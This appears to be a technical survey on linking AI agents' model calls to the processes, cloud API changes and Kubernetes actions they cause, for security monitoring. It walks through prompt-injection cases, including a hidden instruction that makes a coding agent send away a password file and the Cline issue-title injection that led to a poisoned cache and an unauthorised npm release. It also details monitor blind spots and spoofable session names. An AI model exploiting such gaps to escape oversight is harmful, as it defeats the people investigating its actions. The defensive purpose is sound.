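Some Linux harnesses also change the text before bash interprets it. Terminus-2, an agent used in coding benchmarks, types its commands into an interactive bash session, where a tab can trigger automatic completion and an exclamation mark can recall an earlier command. In public runs of Terminus-2 and a related agent, Yang and colleagues found 245 batches of keystrokes that contained one of these hazards, and 186 of them changed when typed. OpenHands, another coding agent, altered some commands by escaping special characters.

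The problem was more common on Windows. Yang and colleagues picked out the calls most at risk there, such as those with pairs of backslashes, blocks of embedded text or at least 1,000 characters. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of its 7,491 at-risk calls by merging backslash pairs or cutting long commands short. PowerShell, the standard Windows shell, altered some arguments when passing them to another program, so `console.log("test")` could arrive as `console.log(test)`. In total, 1,199 calls were changed, about 2.5% of the 47,828 in the Windows collection. AgentSight runs on Linux, but a similar monitor for Windows would have to allow for these changes.

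A command that was changed before it ran is still linked to the model's response, because that response caused it to run. In 535 of the 663 calls that ran with merged backslashes, the agent received no error, so the session log would show an ordinary success, and someone who read only the model traffic would describe the wrong action.

Allowing for small differences in the text is hard because two different strings can have the same effect when a shell runs them. Yang and colleagues tested their method against human judgements on 115 pairs of sent and received commands. The method parses both versions by the rules of the program that received them, and it agreed with the human judgements on all 115 pairs. Plain string comparison wrongly classed as changed 15 of the 35 pairs whose meaning had not changed. They built the method to find faults in harnesses, but a monitor could use it to decide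 whether a process matches a tool call.

Comparing the text of the reply with the events that follow will not help with Bühler and colleagues' helper script, however. The reply contains only the script's name, while the suspicious events refer to key files and a remote host. If the model wrote the script itself, those names may appear in an earlier reply, which a search of the whole session would find but a search limited to the last half second would miss.

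### Leaving a link blank

AgentSight collects signals in favour of a link. Wong and Chen's ExecWeave, from October 2026, is stricter. Its optional matching program searches a limited period for processes whose program name and command line fit the command the agent reported. It records a link, labelled as inferred, only if exactly one process fits. Wong and Chen argue that a false link can do more harm than an admitted gap, because one agent may be blamed for another's action.

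On a busy server, this rule would leave many `ls` commands unlinked. That seems acceptable for an investigation, because a reader of the trace then knows which connections still need other evidence.

The rule can also fail because the only matching process in the records may not be the only one that ran. In Wong and Chen's deliberately difficult tests, the program correctly made no link when several candidates were visible, but it could make a false link when the right process was missing from the records. For example, if two agents run `pytest` in the same second and the recorder misses one of the processes, the other looks like a unique match, and the program may assign it to the wrong agent.

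ExecWeave's portable recorder, which is meant to work on Windows, macOS and Linux, is prone to such gaps. It checks the machine at intervals, so a short-lived process can start and finish between two checks. It also increased the median running time of three fixed workloads on Linux by between 62.3% and 408.8%.

AgentSight's kernel probes record events as they happen, so they should miss fewer short-lived processes, but they do not capture everything. The kernel monitor in *Agent-Warden* (2026), which tracks processes and files without interpreting the agent's purpose, misses operations that a program submits through io_uring, a Linux facility for queueing file and network requests. It also misses reads and writes to files that a program has mapped into memory. AgentSight probably has similar gaps, since its probes watch ordinary system calls such as `openat2` and `connect`.

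### The second model

After linking the events, AgentSight arranges them in a structured log and puts the log in a prompt that instructs another language model to act as a security analyst. This model returns a written analysis and a confidence score. It runs in the background because its replies take time and cost money.

The matching stage looks for what caused an action. The second model judges whether the action makes sense for the task, which is closer to asking whether it was authorised. A build that reads `/etc/passwd` and sends it to another computer looks wrong to anyone who knows what a build normally does, even without a rule for that exact sequence. Zheng and colleagues also used this stage to diagnose an agent that kept repeating a failed web search, and they used AgentSight's traces to study delays among six cooperating agents.

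Errors in the trace carry over into the analysis. If the matching stage has attached an unrelated process to a response, the second model will treat that process as part of the agent's work. The second model may also read text written by the attacker, because the trace can include the web page or file that misled the first agent. Bühler and colleagues warn that models used as judges can give different answers to the same input, overlook details and be misled by hostile text in a tool's output. The confidence score also calls for caution, because Zheng and colleagues do not report how often a high score was correct.

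Bühler and colleagues use fixed rules instead in AgentSpy. Each alert lists the rule, the system call that matched it and the process responsible, so an analyst can check why it was raised. The general rules detected four of the five kinds of attack in their test and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. However, the rules can detect only behavior that someone has written a rule for, and they don't show which of the model's replies led to the action. A sensible approach would be to use rules to raise alerts and a second model to help an analyst interpret the trace, with the original events available to check that model's interpretation.

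### Overhead and the prompt-injection test

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with the monitor and three times without. Bao and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 on similar tasks, with a newer version of Claude Code and five runs.

| Task | Time without and with AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues | Overhead, Zheng and colleagues | Overhead, Bao and colleagues |
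|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s, 132.33 s | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s, 23.64 s | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s, 92.72 s | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The original paper's figure of less than 3% overhead is true of the average but not of two of the three tasks. The 4.9% overhead amounts to about one second. Network delays and the number of model calls vary from run to run, so three runs are too few to show whether AgentSight caused that second. Both sets of results show a small overhead, so it is practical to leave the monitor running.

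There is much less evidence that the links are correct. In the prompt-injection test, a hidden instruction led a coding agent to send away a password file. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, producing a trace that ran from the agent's first visit to the malicious page to the outgoing transfer. The second model gave the trace a high-confidence attack score and flagged a mismatch between the agent's actions and its stated goal.

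This shows that the method can reconstruct a real attack from start to finish. Reducing the trace from 521 events to 37 makes it about 14 times shorter, but these counts don't show how many of the 37 had the right link or whether the merging lost anything important. Zheng and colleagues report case studies with no error rate for the links. They also don't report how the second model scored the same build without the hidden instruction, which would have shown whether it could tell the two apart.

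The newer systems have not filled this gap. Wong and Chen present their difficult cases as a check on the program's limits, not a measure of its accuracy. Bao and colleagues say they have not yet measured how accurate the links are. King and colleagues provide the closest available figure, zero misplaced events in 8,240, but it applies to entire sessions in separate containers. Testing the harder task of matching one response to one command would require a harness that logs each tool call's identifier with the process the call starts. Researchers could hide those records from the monitor, let it infer the links, and then count the wrong links and the missed ones separately.

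## Matching model calls to privileged API calls and infrastructure changes

An investigator can't use a process tree to trace a firewall change in a cloud account back to the harness. For ticket 4812, the provider's audit log lists the requester only as `support-agent`, so the investigator has to show that the program using that account had just called a model, and that the model's response contained the request to open the database port.

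Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a cluster of machines, adds a further step. It accepts changes through its own API and logs each request. If an agent requests three more copies of a program, the log entry for that request shows the agent's account. Kubernetes' own controllers then create the copies, and the entries for those steps show the controllers.

### The fields of an audit entry

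CloudTrail is the audit log of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. The CloudTrail fields below come from AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* and *CloudTrail userIdentity element*. The fields for a Kubernetes cluster come from Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* and Google Cloud's *Kubernetes audit logs*.

| Information | CloudTrail | Kubernetes |
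|---|---|---|
| Time | `eventTime` | `requestReceivedTimestamp`, `stageTimestamp` |
| Identity | `userIdentity` | `user` |
| Session | Session name, inside `arn` and `principalId` | Credential ID, in the extra details under `user` |
| Source address | `sourceIPAddress` | `sourceIPs` |
| Client software | `userAgent` | `userAgent` |
| Operation | `eventSource`, `eventName` | `verb`, `objectRef` |
| Parameters | `requestParameters` | `requestObject`, if the cluster logs request bodies |
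| Result | `responseElements`, `errorCode` | `responseStatus` |

Programs on AWS usually work through roles. A role is a set of permissions that a program takes on for a limited time by calling `AssumeRole`. The caller chooses a session name, and AWS includes it in the log entry for every request made with the temporary credentials.

CloudTrail's `eventTime` is when a request finished. AWS's sample entries give it to the second, so a model call and the change it caused can have the same timestamp. Entries can also arrive late or out of order, so a detector should sort by event time and search recent periods more than once.

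For a read-only request, `responseElements` is empty, so the log can show that an agent read a setting but not what it learned. A successful result shows only that the role had permission, not that the company wanted the change. The Kubernetes documentation also warns that the client supplies the user agent, which "must not be trusted", and that a client can set every source address in the list except the last.

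### Finding the model call

The best record of a model call is the provider's invocation log, if the customer has one. Bedrock, the AWS service that runs models from several companies, can write such a log, but AWS leaves it off by default. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, each entry includes the model, the time, the caller's role and session name, and the full request and reply. Any request or reply body over 100 KB goes into a separate file. In a long session, requests will pass that limit because the harness resends the history, but the replies, which contain the tool calls, seldom will.

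The log covers only calls to `bedrock-runtime`, one of Bedrock's web addresses. CloudTrail records calls to another, `bedrock-mantle`, even when the harness makes them through OpenAI's or Anthropic's software library, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*.

CloudTrail records ordinary model calls by default, under names such as `InvokeModel` and `Converse`. The sample log entry in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* includes the caller and the model but not the prompt or the reply. An investigator could learn from such an entry that `support-agent` called a model at 09:14:30, but not that the model's reply included a request to open a port. Calls to Bedrock's own agent service, such as `InvokeAgent`, are data events, a high-volume class that CloudTrail records only if the customer turns it on.

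When Bedrock streams a reply, CloudTrail adds a second entry after the stream ends, with the same operation name, caller and address. Only `eventType` separates the two, so a rule that ignores it will count one call as two. The second entry is still useful because it gives the token counts and the request number of the original call.

If the harness calls OpenAI or Anthropic directly, the cloud audit log has no entry for the model call, and the investigator has only a network record of the harness's server connecting to the provider. To match that record to a cloud change, the investigator needs the workload identity, the account that the cloud or cluster assigns to a running program. An inventory may show, for example, that the server holds the role `support-agent`. If it doesn't, the investigator can check whether the network record and the audit entry share a source address, though several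 programs can use the same address.

### Command-line clients and library calls

An agent can open the port by running an `aws ec2` command in bash. The shell starts AWS's command-line client as a separate process, and the kernel's records contain the full command and the parent process. The investigator can link the model's reply to that process and then match the process's arguments to the audit entry.

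The `open_port` tool instead calls boto3, AWS's Python library, inside the harness's process. No new process starts, and the kernel records only an encrypted connection.

The user agent in CloudTrail often shows how the caller made the request. In an AWS sample entry for starting a server, it begins `aws-cli/2.13.5` and ends `command/ec2.start-instances`. The user agent in the sample Bedrock entry begins `Boto3/1.28.62` and names no command. If CloudTrail shows a command-line request from `support-agent` but the harness's server has no matching process, either the recorder missed the process or someone used the credential on another machine. The source address is worth a quick check, because use on another machine may mean that the credential has been stolen.

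### A sequence rule

The following rule looks for a workload that calls a model and soon afterwards uses a value from the response to make a kind of change that is new for that workload. It records a link between the model call and every change it can match, but raises an alert only when the kind of change is new.

```
WINDOW  = 60 seconds
HISTORY = 30 days

for each successful change C in the audit log:
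    calls  = model calls by C.identity that finished
             in the WINDOW before C
    values = distinctive values in C.parameters
             (addresses and names, not ports or regions)

    for each call in calls:
        call.score = number of values that appear in the
                     arguments of the call's tool requests

    best = calls with the highest score, if above zero

    if best contains exactly one call:
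        record a link from that call to C
        if C.identity made no successful change
           of C.type in the HISTORY before C:
            raise an alert
```

To run it on ticket 4812, suppose that the company uses AWS and that the harness calls its model through Bedrock with the same role it uses for everything else. In the rejected first attempt, the model gave the firewall group's name as `report-db`. With invented entries, and the tool requests copied in from the invocation log, the records are:

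```
09:14:05  support-agent/harness  Converse
          r-1 requests  grep 203.0.113.40 /var/log/gateway.log

09:14:18  support-agent/harness  Converse
          r-2 requests  open_port group=report-db
                        port=5432 from=203.0.113.40

09:14:19  support-agent/harness  AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress
          group=report-db  port=5432  from=203.0.113.40/32
          error: InvalidGroup.NotFound

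09:14:30  support-agent/harness  Converse
          r-3 requests  open_port group=reports-db
                        port=5432 from=203.0.113.40

09:14:31  support-agent/harness  AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress
          group=reports-db  port=5432  from=203.0.113.40/32
          success
```

The rule skips the failed request at 09:14:19. For the change at 09:14:31, it finds three model calls in the window, all containing the customer's address. Only `r-3` also contains `reports-db`, so it scores two and the others score one, and the rule links `r-3` to the change. Accepting any shared value would have left three candidates. If `support-agent` has not added a firewall rule in the past 30 days, the rule also raises an alert.

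The history must exclude failed requests. If it included the failed attempt at 09:14:19, the successful retry 12 seconds later would not count as new and would not trigger an alert.

The rule searches only the tool requests in the reply because the address came from the ticket, which the harness sent to the model with every request. A search of the prompts would therefore match every call in the run. Searching the whole reply could also produce false matches. For example, an ordinary program might ask a model to summarise each ticket, and the program itself might then open a port to whatever address the customer typed into a form. The summary and the firewall rule would contain the same address, even though the model had no part in the change.

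Values can change form between the model call and the API call. AWS writes the single address `203.0.113.40` as `203.0.113.40/32`, and a harness may look up the group name `reports-db` and send the group's internal identifier instead. The matching rule has to convert such values before comparing them. As with shell commands, a longer time window produces more coincidental matches.

Once the support agent has opened a port for one customer, the novelty test won't raise an alert when it opens another the next day, unless the company defines the type of change more narrowly, for example by including the firewall group. The test can also raise too many alerts for a new agent, because everything it does is new. Neither problem affects the links between model calls and changes, which is why the rule records the links separately from the novelty result. The alert also can't show whether 203.0.113.40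 is on the customer's list of registered addresses.

### Elastic's Bedrock rule

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High Risk Filesystem or Execution Tool Invocation* is a simpler rule that searches the model traffic for signs of execution without using the audit log. Every ten minutes, it searches the past hour of Bedrock's invocation log for prompts containing any of 23 strings, including `/bin/bash`, `subprocess`, `powershell` and `curl `. A match produces a high-severity alert.

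A match shows only that the prompt mentioned something associated with execution, not that the model requested a command or that a harness ran one. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain `subprocess` will trigger the rule, as will a developer who pastes in a script to check. One of the strings, `nc -e`, can connect a shell to a remote computer, but it also occurs inside `rsync -e`, a routine command for copying files.

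The rule would miss the firewall change because neither ticket 4812 nor the `open_port` call, with its group, port and address, contains any of the 23 strings. Agents that use a shell are more likely to match, partly because their standing instructions or tool description may mention `/bin/bash`. In that case every request matches, even when the model only writes a reply to the customer.

Elastic's query doesn't search the reply for these strings, although it includes the reply in the alert. It may still catch a command one step late, because the harness normally sends the model's earlier tool calls back in the next prompt. For the same reason, a single mention of `curl ` can match again on every later request in the session.

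Elastic lists coding assistants and security tools among this rule's expected false alarms. In its guide, Elastic tells analysts to find out whether anything ran by checking CloudTrail for activity in the same period, such as a function starting in AWS's Lambda service or a remote command on a server. Analysts therefore have to do by hand the matching that the sequence rule does automatically. This rule may help them choose which prompts to read in an application that has no reason to discuss shell commands, but for a coding agent it would mostly produce false alarms.

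### Detection for hosted agents

A cloud provider that hosts the agent can avoid some of the work of matching activity to model calls. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a service for agents that run on Google's own Agent Runtime. Because Google knows which runtime and account belong to the agent, it can attribute activity to the agent without first finding a model call.

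The service includes a watcher process inside the runtime that collects information about processes, scripts and software libraries. A language-processing model checks Bash and Python scripts for malicious code. The watcher can take up to a minute to start. Apart from the hourly script, the run for ticket 4812 took less than a minute, so a runtime that started afresh for each ticket could finish before the watcher recorded anything.

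The other part reads audit logs and the runtime's output. Its detectors flag, for example, an agent's account that requests its own permissions, creates access tokens for other accounts, or copies data out of the organisation. Google rates a request for the account's own permissions as low severity if it succeeded and high severity if it was denied. None of these agent-specific detectors covers a new firewall rule, although Google's general detectors run alongside them.

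Google marked all of these detectors as previews, and its overview gives no rates for missed attacks or false alarms. The usefulness of some will depend heavily on the agent's purpose. For example, one detector is triggered by running a compiler, which may be informative for a support agent but not for one that builds software. The detectors also attribute activity to the agent as a whole, so they would not distinguish something the harness did on its own from something the model requested.

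Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for agents, starts from the agent's own log instead. It published queries for AgentCore, the AWS service for hosting agents, after the monitoring company GreyNoise reported attempts to make AI systems contact outside addresses. The first query extracts web addresses from log messages, removes those on an approved list and counts the rest by host. The second retrieves the session and agent identifiers from messages that contain a given suspicious host.

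The second query identifies a particular session for the investigator to read, which Google's account-level findings may not do. Like Elastic's rule, the first query may match a web address that appears in a log message only because a user typed it. Zenity Labs treats outbound requests as confirmation that the agent acted, but only some of the addresses the query finds belong to requests. Matching the host to a network record would show whether a request was made.

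Zenity's sample list of approved hosts includes everything under `amazonaws.com`, the domain most AWS services use. Its queries therefore filter out calls to AWS's firewall API along with routine traffic. They are suited to finding agents that contact hosts not on the list, but an investigator still needs CloudTrail to find agents that change their own cloud account.

AgentCore does not automatically log the address of the person using the agent. Zenity Labs advises developers to capture it in the application in front of the agent and pass it along, which would help an investigator identify who started a session.

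### Shared and borrowed identities

Matching becomes harder when more than one agent or person uses the same identity. At the lowest level of maturity AWS describes for managing agents, agents use shared keys, some roles serve both agents and people, and the audit trail doesn't clearly separate the two. The sequence rule may then pair a program's model call with a change someone else made. AWS recommends a separate role for each type of agent, with a name that distinguishes it from human roles.

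A separate role doesn't distinguish parallel sessions of the same agent. If the harness handles tickets 4812 and 4813 at the same time, both runs appear as `support-agent/harness`. Their parameter values will usually differ, but two customers asking for the same kind of report may produce identical requests. The temporary access key's ID could help if each run has its own credentials, though AWS sometimes omits that field or leaves it blank.

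Coding agents on a developer's laptop often use the developer's own credentials. In the Help Net Security interview *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*, Zohaib Ahmed, who runs the software company Resemble AI, said that in most logs this activity looks like "that person being very busy". He suggested starting with records of the permissions employees granted to outside applications, then looking at new personal API keys and outbound traffic to model providers. Those records can reveal that an employee has an agent, but they don't show whether the employee or the agent took a later action.

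AWS runs several MCP servers through which agents can call its services, including one that gives access to over 15,000 operations. When a request passes through one of these servers, AWS writes the server's name, for example `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`, into the `invokedBy`, `sourceIPAddress` and `userAgent` fields of the log entry. The entry also keeps the developer's role and session name, so an investigator can tell whose credential the agent used and that the request came through the MCP server.

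The mark replaces the developer's network address with the server's name, so the address is lost from the entry. AWS also classifies these requests as data events, so a company that hasn't turned on data-event logging may have no entries for them.

More importantly, the same agent can run `aws s3 rm` in a shell or call boto3 from a script. That request goes straight to AWS with the developer's credentials and carries no mark. AWS acknowledges this and recommends steering agents through MCP servers and limiting their shell access. A marked entry is good evidence that an MCP client made the request. Because a missing mark is no evidence that a person made it, the investigator has to return to the process records when the laptop has a coding agent.

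An agent can also act through an intermediary, such as a Lambda function. The function runs under its own role, so its changes appear under that role. CloudTrail's `inScopeOf` field can identify the function, and the investigator can then look for the request that started it.

### Tools on the provider's servers

When a tool runs on someone else's servers, the provider's logs determine what the customer can recover. For its hosted MCP server, AWS records in CloudTrail an exact copy of the tool's parameters, the result, an error flag and a session identifier. This entry matches a tool call much more closely than an ordinary audit entry does. Tool names may differ slightly because CloudTrail drops the prefix that the MCP client adds. For example, `aws___retrieve_skill` becomes `retrieve_skill`.

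The change that the tool then makes has its own log entry, and AWS's sample of such an entry doesn't include the MCP session identifier. The investigator again has to match the two entries by identity, time and parameters, but both are now in the same log, and the first contains the tool's full request.

Tools that a model provider runs, such as hosted code execution, act before the model's reply comes back, so a change can be logged before the model call ends. If a hosted tool had opened the port, the change might appear at 09:14:31 and the end of the model call at 09:14:33. The sequence rule would find no finished call and make no link. For these tools, the rule has to search for model calls that were in progress at the time of the change, which requires their start times as well as their end times. The source address in the audit entry would belong to the provider or its hosting company.

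### A run identifier in the session name

Most of the guesswork above comes from a session name that is the same for every run. AWS's own sample code has this fault, since it gives every session the name `mcp-server-session`. The developer can put the run's identifier there instead:

```python
sts.assume_role(
    RoleArn="arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/support-agent",
    RoleSessionName="s-4812.t-3",
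    SourceIdentity="ticketing-service"
)
```

Every request made with the resulting credentials then has an identity ending in `support-agent/s-4812.t-3`, where `s-4812` is the harness's session and `t-3` is the tool call in which the agent asked for the port. An investigator who finds the firewall rule can read the tool call's identifier from the audit entry and use it to find response `r-3`, without searching a time window or comparing addresses.

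This requires a new session for each tool call. AWS already recommends that so the harness can attach a policy to each session that restricts it to what the tool needs. A harness that keeps one session for the whole run could use `s-4812` alone, which would still separate parallel runs. For model calls, Bedrock lets the caller attach labels to each request, which appear in the invocation log. If the harness also puts `s-4812` in those labels, both logs contain the same join key.

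The source identity records who started the work and stays with the credentials even if the program uses them to take on another role. An administrator can require it, according to AWS's *Logging IAM and Amazon STS API calls with Amazon CloudTrail*. In the web application for one of AWS's own agents, many users share one role, and AWS sets each user's identifier as the session's source identity. The agent's calls to other services carry the same identifier, while its reasoning and tool calls go to a separate journal. AWS also lets a caller attach tags to a session, but in its example they appear in the log entry for `AssumeRole`, and an investigator needs the session name to connect that entry to later requests.

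Kubernetes has a comparable identifier. Each token it issues to a program can have its own ID, which appears in the audit entries for the program's requests and in the entry that records who obtained the token. *KEP-4193*, the Kubernetes proposal for this feature, gives the example of an administrator who traces strange requests back to the person who authorised the token. If the harness obtains a new token for each run, the IDs distinguish one run from another. Where people and programs sign in to a cluster with AWS identities, the cluster's log can also contain the AWS session name, following a change recorded in GitHub's *Enrich Audit Logs with additional AWS Identity details* (2021). A detection rule published on detection.fyi, *Kubernetes Service Account Token Created via TokenRequest API*, lists both values among the fields to check.

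The session name is only as reliable as the program that sets it. If the agent's shell can call `AssumeRole`, a command written by the model can set any name, including that of another run. The harness should therefore request the credentials itself and keep the more powerful ones out of the agent's reach. Credentials also outlive the tool call. AWS's sample requests them for an hour, so a background process that the agent left running could make a change 40 minutes later under the name `s-4812.t-3`. A cloud job that the agent schedules usually runs under its own role, so its API calls won't carry the session name.

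## Many actions from one small inbound event

If every log includes a run identifier, an investigator can find and count all the actions that followed from ticket 4812. Their pattern can help show whether a model planned them or a program worked through a fixed list.

### How one request leads to dozens of actions

A ticket usually describes a problem, and whoever handles it decides what steps to take. For ticket 4812, the agent searched a log before it asked for a firewall rule. Each result can lead the model to request another action, so the length of the run depends on what the agent finds.

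Most runs are short. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex. The median request led to two tool calls, but one in ten led to at least 30 and one in a hundred to at least 113. Bug fixes tend to take more calls than the median. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) reports that most models made 20 to 40 tool calls per task on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from GitHub, while a small model made 7 to 10. *Codified Context* (2026) covers agents working on one complex codebase. Over 80% of the developers' prompts had 100 words or fewer, and each prompt led to about six further steps. The agents also had project instructions loaded in advance, so the prompt was only part of what the model read.

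Sub-agents can multiply the number of actions. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 354 programming tasks, once with sub-agents available and once without. The main agent decided how many sub-agents to start, if any, and what each would do. The table gives the mean number of shell calls per task for SWE-bench Verified and for RepoZero, whose tasks involve rebuilding software in another programming language.

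| Agent | Bug reports, without and with sub-agents | RepoZero, without and with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 53.1, 115.8 | 60.4, 135.9 |
| Claude Code | 19.3, 21.3 | 23.0, 232.1 |
| Kimi Code | 19.9, 23.8 | 15.7, 41.2 |

Claude Code made ten times as many shell calls on RepoZero when it used sub-agents, but it completed 26.7% of the tasks, compared with 42.7% without them. A high call count is therefore a poor measure of how much useful work an agent did.

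Some sub-agents can start sub-agents of their own. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a design in which each one has the same tools and the same ability to delegate as its parent. If every agent makes *a* tool calls, and every agent above the lowest level starts *b* sub-agents, then *d* levels of sub-agents bring the total to

*a*(1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*).

With ten calls per agent, three sub-agents each and two levels, one message leads to 130 tool calls.

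Zheng and colleagues used AgentSight to record six Claude Code sub-agents developing software together. The merged record contained 3,153 events. The front-end and test agents sometimes had to wait for other work to finish, and competition for locked files caused many retries, so part of the activity came from the agents interfering with each other.

However, the recording is weak evidence about fan-out. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many inbound events started the work, how long it took, or how many events a single agent would have produced on the same job. Their events are also system records. One tool call can produce many of these, and the total depends on how aggressively AgentSight merges them, so 3,153 isn't usefully comparable with a count of tool calls from a harness's log.

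### Four measures

In the definitions below, an action is a tool call that the harness carried out, or a later run of something a tool call installed.

- Actions per event: the number of actions linked to one inbound event within the observation window.
- Services touched: the number of separate systems that received at least one of those actions, such as a server, a cloud account or an email provider.
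- Longest causal chain: the largest number of actions in a row in which each one started the next or returned something that the next one used.
- Variation between runs: how much the counts and the order of tools differ among runs started by the same kind of event.

Ticket 4812 led to four actions on two services before cron's first run. The longest chain was two actions, because the model used the error from the rejected firewall request to correct the next one.

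The definition of a chain depends on what "used" means. An agent working alone has its earlier results in context before each new call, so a loose reading would put all its actions in one chain. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, uses a stricter test that links two tool calls if text from the first call's response reappears in the second call's arguments. This works for a copied address or file path but can miss a correction like the one in ticket 4812, where the error may not have contained the right name.

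For variation in a count, a simple measure is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the order of tools, Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, defines the similarity of two runs as

1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence),

where an edit adds, removes or replaces one tool name. Averaging over all pairs of runs gives a score between 0 and 1, and identical sequences score 1.

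### Fixed pipelines and agents

Build pipelines and message queues also turn one event into many actions. Suppose that the company in the ticket 4812 example also has a pipeline that starts whenever a developer submits code. It always fetches the code, compiles it, tests it and uploads the result. With invented figures, three runs each of the pipeline and the support agent might look like this:

| | First run | Second run | Third run |
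|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: actions | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pipeline: services | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent: ticket | Missing email | Slow reports | Wrong invoice |
| Agent: actions | 9 | 31 | 14 |
| Agent: services | 2 | 5 | 3 |

An alert for more than eight actions would separate the agent from the pipeline here. It would fail if the pipeline ran 40 tests in parallel, because the pipeline's count would then be higher than any of the agent's.

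Variation separates the agent from the pipeline better. The pipeline makes the same number of calls each time, whether that number is four or 40, and its sequences have a similarity of 1. The agent averages 18 actions with a standard deviation of 11.5, or 0.64 of the mean. Its sequences can't be very similar because their lengths differ so much. Even if each shorter sequence fitted perfectly inside the longer ones, the three pairs would have similarities of 9/31, 9/14 and 14/31, an average of 0.46.

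The number of actions a fixed program takes can also vary with the event. For example, a program may put one message on a queue for each item in an order, so an order for 30 items produces 30 messages. The investigator should therefore compare events that match in fields such as the number of items. If the actions still vary with the wording of the inbound message, a model becomes a more likely explanation.

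A program that calls a model can also have fixed steps. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a question-answering program that always searched a set of documents before a model wrote the answer. In a second version, a model decided whether the search was necessary, and the program skipped it for 90% of questions. The first version would look like any other pipeline, and the second adds only one branch.

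Agents can also be quite regular. Yagubyan gave six models 19 short office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times. The average similarity of the tool sequences was 0.87, falling to 0.79 for deliberately vague requests. The arguments were less consistent, with a score of 0.69. These runs repeated identical requests with simulated tools that always gave the same results, so real tickets should produce more variation. An agent that handles only clear, routine tickets could still look like a pipeline if judged only by the order of its tool calls, so a company that can send the same test ticket several times should compare the arguments too.

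Longer tasks seem to vary more. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on the same bug report four times. The most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many. Tokens are only a rough measure of actions, but the expensive runs also viewed and edited the same files more often.

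This pattern does not establish whether the actions were harmful. Zavrak trained classifiers to tell attacked agent sessions from normal ones. Classifiers given only tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments scored about 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A comparable classifier given the text of the arguments and responses scored 0.89. Attacks of this kind mostly change the content of the calls, not their structure. *TraceAegis* (2025), another detector, also uses both the order of tool calls and their inputs and outputs.

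### Choosing the observation window

The window opens when the inbound event arrives and can close when the run ends, if the harness records that. Otherwise the investigator needs a time limit, preferably based on how long earlier runs took. In Zhu and colleagues' collection, the median request took 38 seconds, but one in ten took at least 6.4 minutes and one in a hundred took at least 43.9 minutes. A five-minute limit would cut off more than a tenth of the runs, probably including many of those with the most actions. For these developers, 45 minutes would be a sensible initial limit, but the limit for a support agent should be based on that agent's own run times.

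Closing the window after a period of silence is riskier. Chang and colleagues examined 35,037 sessions of a coding agent in commercial use and found that the median session spent 20% of its lifetime running the model or tools. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, and some lasted overnight. An agent may be waiting for a person's approval or for a sub-agent to finish, so a two-minute limit would split some runs and leave the later actions with no apparent cause.

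As with matching commands, a longer window includes more unrelated work. If tickets arrive every five minutes on average, a 45-minute window contains about nine others, so the investigator needs the run identifiers to tell their actions apart. It also helps to keep a separate count of actions that occur after the run ends. In a two-hour window, cron's runs at 10:00 and 11:00 would raise the total for ticket 4812 from four to six, and the total would keep rising for as long as the hourly job existed.

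### The Cline issue

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose code is on GitHub. In December 2025 its developers added a workflow that started Claude whenever someone opened an issue (a bug report or request). *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's own account, says that anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow and that the agent could run shell commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered that an issue's title could carry a prompt injection and reported this to Cline on 1 January. After getting no response, he published the details on 9 February in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026).

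Someone else had apparently used the weakness by then. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed the events with an AI investigation tool and a public archive of GitHub activity. A defender with access to all the logs could have seen entries in roughly this order:

| Time (UTC) | Log entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January, 03:51 | An outside account opens issue 8904 | Public archive |
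| Soon after | The issue triggers the workflow, which starts Claude | Workflow settings |
| During the run | Claude calls its Bash tool to install a package from an outsider's copy of the code | Khan's log from a test copy |
| During the run | The package's install script downloads and runs another script | Install script that Bargury recovered |
| After that | Junk data pushes old files out of the project's shared cache, and altered files replace them | Attack method that Khan and Rizwan describe |
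| 28 January, 03:56 | Someone closes the issue and changes its title | Public archive |
| 31 January to 3 February | The nightly release workflow fails at a cleanup step, with no output | Khan's observation |
| 17 February, 11:26 | An unauthorised version of Cline appears on npm, a public software registry | Rizwan |

The unauthorised version installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent, on users' machines and was available for about eight hours. Cline had tried to cancel its publishing credentials on 9 February but deleted the wrong npm token.

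The evidence is stronger for the start and end of this sequence than for the middle. Bargury is highly confident that the attacker got in through issue 8904. Khan calls the issue workflow the most obvious path but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. Rizwan confirms the vulnerable workflow and the stolen token but does not publish the agent's tool calls from the real run.

An alert based on the number of tool calls could easily have missed this attack, since a single installation command was enough to begin it. The causal chain was much more distinctive. Over 20 days, it ran from that command through the install script, the cache and the nightly workflow to the published package, crossing from a job that sorted bug reports into one that held publishing credentials. A 45-minute window would have covered only the first few steps, and the investigator would then have had to follow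 the altered cache files to the workflow that used them.

### Batches, long sessions and sampling

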